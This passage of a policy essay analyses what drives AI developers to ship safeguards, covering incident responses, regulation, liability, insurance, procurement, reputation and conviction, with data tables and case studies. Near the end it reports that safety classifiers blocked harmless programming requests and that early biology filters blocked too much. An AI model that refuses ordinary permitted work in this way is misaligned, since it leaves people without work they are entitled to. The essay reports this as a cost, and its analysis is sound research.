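Developers often wait for outside pressure before shipping a safeguard that doesn't serve their business, but not always. OpenAI limited realistic faces in DALL·E 2 before any scandal of its own. Google also watermarked Gemini's text early, but this is a weaker counterexample because its search business gave it a reason to.

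Anthropic's classifiers are harder to categorize. They protect third parties and were expensive at first, and Anthropic added them to keep a promise it had written itself.

Without outside pressure, safeguards that protect people other than the user tend to arrive later and at fewer companies. OpenAI held back its text watermark for years, and xAI let users edit photos of strangers to undress them long after other companies had blocked this.

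### What companies do after an incident

Outside pressure often isn't enough either. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI controversies. They listed possible responses based on 200 cases, then used GPT-4 Turbo to look for each response in the full set.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
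|---|---|---|
| Public statement by whoever caused the harm | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| Fine or other punishment | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Permanent or long-term withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

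Companies were more than four times as likely to make a statement as to change the system's design. Regulators were responsible for 101 of the 114 punishments, and their cases were far more likely than private lawsuits to have concrete consequences.

The smaller percentages are rough because GPT-4 Turbo matched human coders about 87% of the time, and a 13% error rate is large compared with a result of 11%. Companies fix some faults without announcing it, so the true share of design changes may be higher. Many of the incidents involve other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, so the figures may not apply to chatbots.

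*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 48 of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database had at least one report that the database's editors had labelled as a response. Only five of those reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. In them, the companies said they intended to learn from the incident but did not say what they would do differently.

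Richards and colleagues also noticed that organisations seemed to get fuller responses than individual users. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation, but after the Tay scandal it published a blog post. The comparison rests on a handful of cases, but the pattern makes sense if companies respond most to those who can cost them business.

### What other explanations predict

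The table splits customers and outside pressure into narrower explanations, adds the convictions of leaders and staff, and lists what we should see if each were the main cause.

| Main cause | When safeguards appear | Limits by country | Companies that do most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability | After lawsuits, or when one looks likely | Strongest where people can easily sue | Those with many consumers and a lot to lose |
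| Expected regulation | While a law is pending | Only where the law will apply, unless one version is cheaper | Those the law will cover |
| Reputation | Within days of bad publicity | Few | Well-known brands |
| Business customers' demands | At launch or before a large contract | Few, but settings vary by customer | Those that sell to businesses |
| Insurers' terms | When a company buys or renews cover | Vary with the insurance market | Those that need outside cover |
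| Rivals' behaviour | Soon after a rival acts | Few | Close competitors, all to a similar degree |
| Convictions | Before an incident, even at a loss | Few | Those whose leaders or staff worry most |

These causes overlap. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity, for example, and both can lead to a new law.

### Acting early to prevent a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves so that nobody will bother to regulate them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) developed this idea into an economic theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. It depends on the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money.

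Suppose a law would be worth 10 units to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, people gain 6 by campaigning, so they campaign. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth 7, a law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so people don't campaign. The companies have then provided less than the law would have required, and they can choose how to do it. If campaigning cost 12, companies wouldn't need to provide any safeguards to prevent a campaign.

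Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on toxic chemical releases. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that this growth led companies to release less.

If this theory explains AI safeguards, companies should do more when a law looks likely, stop a little short of what it would require, and do less when the threat fades. The record fits fairly well. Large developers promised to mark AI images and report on their models in 2023, when Washington was considering regulation. In 2025, after a new administration had turned against regulation, several published model cards late or not at all. But California was working on its own law that year, so the threat hadn't disappeared, and competition was also increasing.

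*Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), an article by Lyon for a general audience, compares two cases from the chemical industry. After a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the American industry's trade association made all its members join a safety programme called Responsible Care. It wanted to regain public trust and prevent stricter regulation. The association's former president called the programme the industry's "franchise to operate", which is close to OpenAI's phrase "license to operate".

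DuPont did the opposite and helped bring about a stricter rule. It was the largest maker of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and profits were low. It also led the development of substitutes. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making CFCs, which showed governments that a ban was affordable. Two years later they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and DuPont gained more from this than its rivals.

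Anthropic's position partly resembles DuPont's. It has made its classifiers cheap to run and is calling for laws on safety testing, which could be more expensive for less careful rivals. But a company that sincerely fears its own technology would also call for such laws, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't establish a commercial motive.

Expected regulation best explains the recent spread of text watermarks. OpenAI decided to turn one on by default only in the EU, which would be hard to explain by concern for its reputation or a belief in watermarking.

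### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits probably did the most to speed up protections for teenagers. OpenAI and Character.AI both added important protections soon after bereaved parents sued, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors as more lawsuits were filed.

Fear of liability can also make a company more secretive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies and insurers may turn to lawyers instead of safety engineers, and hide what they learn from an accident in case a court treats it as evidence of negligence. Evidence from cyber insurance supports this concern. Fear of liability may be one reason AI companies publish more about what their models can do than about the risks.

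Liability is least effective at preventing disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. If it thinks only about its own money, it will spend too little on prevention. So fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

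Insurance could correct some of this if insurers charged careful companies less or refused to cover careless ones. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, since customers already push companies to make safe products. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but still sees limits to the market and concludes that governments would have to require cover.

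So far insurers have mostly backed away from covering AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026. State regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers can't easily see which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards work, so they struggle to price coverage.

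Some insurers are exceptions. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before offering cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that some insurers offer cover for particular problems, such as declining accuracy, false answers or deepfakes. The paper maps advertised cover, so it doesn't show what insurers would pay.

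Insurance coverage is too small to have much influence on the largest developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million, and specialist AI policies usually stop at $25–50 million. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). None of the safeguards in the earlier cases clearly came from an insurer's demand. Insurers may come to have more influence over smaller businesses, which often can't operate without insurance.

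### Large customers and procurement

Business customers want documentation and protection from embarrassment, but they don't always want more safeguards. A Microsoft customer with psychiatry software, for example, asked for a weaker filter.

Government purchasing could have a large effect on which safeguards become defaults, because a single contract can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Evidence is scarce, and in the best-known case the government pushed for fewer safeguards. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense and rules against using its models to develop weapons. The Reinsurance Association of America's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove certain safeguards and provide "full, unrestricted access", but the company refused.

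The case shows that buyers can demand fewer safeguards as well as more. It is also evidence against the view that Anthropic acts only for commercial reasons, though refusing may have helped its reputation with other customers and with staff.

### Reputation, rivals and conviction

Concern about reputation best explains the quickest fixes. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations within days of the strange replies making news, and closed the loopholes in Designer within days of the Taylor Swift images. Both changes came too soon for a court ruling or a new law to have forced them.

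Reputation gives developers less reason to fix problems the public can't see. In the transparency index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

Companies in the same industry also share some of their reputation. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged trust in every nuclear company. If one developer causes a disaster, careful rivals will suffer too. That gives developers a reason to want common rules, but each still has a reason to spend too little on its own safeguards, because its competitors would bear part of the damage.

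Rivals can lead a developer to strengthen or weaken its safeguards. OpenAI activated its strictest biology protections two months after Anthropic did, but several companies let their model cards slip at about the same time. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that a promise to slow down only if every other leading developer verifiably does so never has to be kept. That worry about conditional promises is fair, though Anthropic's training delay in November didn't depend on its rivals.

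Conviction best explains why developers build safeguards that cost money and protect people from harms that haven't happened. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People who believe this have an obvious reason to build weapons filters. But Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept developing AI despite the danger.

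Differences between companies support this explanation too. xAI and OpenAI face much the same laws and compete for many of the same users, yet they made very different choices about photos of real people. Their leaders' views probably matter, but so does marketing, since xAI attracts some users by being more permissive.

Who owns a company may affect how long its convictions last. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) suggests that the owners of closely held private companies may be willing to give up profit for the public good. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may be less patient. It announced the delay in training its next model soon after they bought in, but one decision is not enough to show whether they will change its behaviour.

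### The costs of acting under pressure

A company in a hurry may fix what people are complaining about and little else. Grok's public account stopped putting women into bikinis but still put them into leotards. A correction can also go too far. Google's Gemini once drew racially diverse Nazis, which Richards and colleagues say may have resulted from overcorrecting for biased images. A slower company might have caught both problems, but the original harm would have continued for longer.

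Some changes affect paperwork more than the product. New York City requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audits, but not to correct the problems an audit finds. Developers can also quietly weaken their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared every public version of twelve developers' safety policies with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Those accounts failed to identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if a general mention of the type of commitment counts as identifying the change. California and the EU have rules on revising these policies, but neither requires companies to list each change.

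Better disclosure rules could help make safeguards a default. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an independent audit that exposed gaps in AI systems' error rates and led the companies to narrow them. Publicity can therefore change how companies behave, at least when outsiders have clear results to compare.

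Safeguards also commonly block harmless requests. The classifier Anthropic added to satisfy the US government blocked more harmless programming requests. Regulators can test for this problem, as China's standard does by checking for both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse. Companies also block too much without being told to, as Anthropic did with its original biology filters.

Age checks put privacy at risk, because a leak of the selfies that adults send to prove their age could do real harm. The alternative is to trust whatever age people type in, which protects few children. A phone that tells apps only a user's age group could reduce how much personal data each company collects, although the phone's maker would still need to know the user's age.

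Small and open developers can find the same rule much harder to follow than Google does. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the EU's marking duties apply even to free, open-source image apps, though these apps can use existing free software to add a watermark. Legislators can also exempt small services, as California does by applying its marking law only above a million monthly users. But someone who wants an unmarked fake can then choose a small app.

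A severe government order may discourage careful companies as well as careless ones. After the US suspended Anthropic's models in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before its next launch and that foreign customers might look for local alternatives. A delay could be useful if OpenAI spent it on testing. But Anthropic had released Fable with unusually strict filters and still lost its sales for almost three weeks, so governments need to say which precautions they consider good enough.

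### Separating cause from coincidence

The more safeguards a company releases, the more likely one is to follow an incident by chance. If a company released 12 a year at random times, at least one would arrive within 30 days after any given incident about 63% of the time. With two a year, the figure would be about 15%. A short gap is therefore much better evidence that the incident prompted the safeguard when the company releases few of them.

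Researchers could correct for this with a version of the shuffling test that Allmendinger and colleagues used. They would need to list every safeguard a company shipped, including those that never made the news, and every incident it faced. They would then move the incidents to random dates many times. If safeguards followed incidents much more often with the real dates than with the random ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

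One way to estimate a law's effect is to compare companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. In an invented example, 40% of image generators just above California's size limit marked their pictures before the law and 70% did afterwards, while the share just below the limit rose from 38% to 50%. The larger services gained 30 points and the smaller ones 12, so the law's estimated effect would be the difference, 18 points. This method would underestimate the effect if small apps got their marks from large companies that had added them because of the law.

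Researchers could also repeat the test of 50 image generators from inside and outside the EU after 2 December 2026, the EU's deadline for marking images from older systems. Marks that appeared only inside the EU would be strong evidence that the law caused them. Marks that appeared everywhere could mean either that the law's effect had spread beyond the EU or that companies had wanted to add them anyway.

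Internal documents could settle some questions that public dates can't. OpenAI says it was already working on protections for distressed users when the Raine family sued. A design for parental controls dated before August 2025 would support that account, and an email moving up the launch because of the lawsuit would support the family's. Both documents could exist, which would mean the lawsuit sped up the launch of controls OpenAI had already planned.
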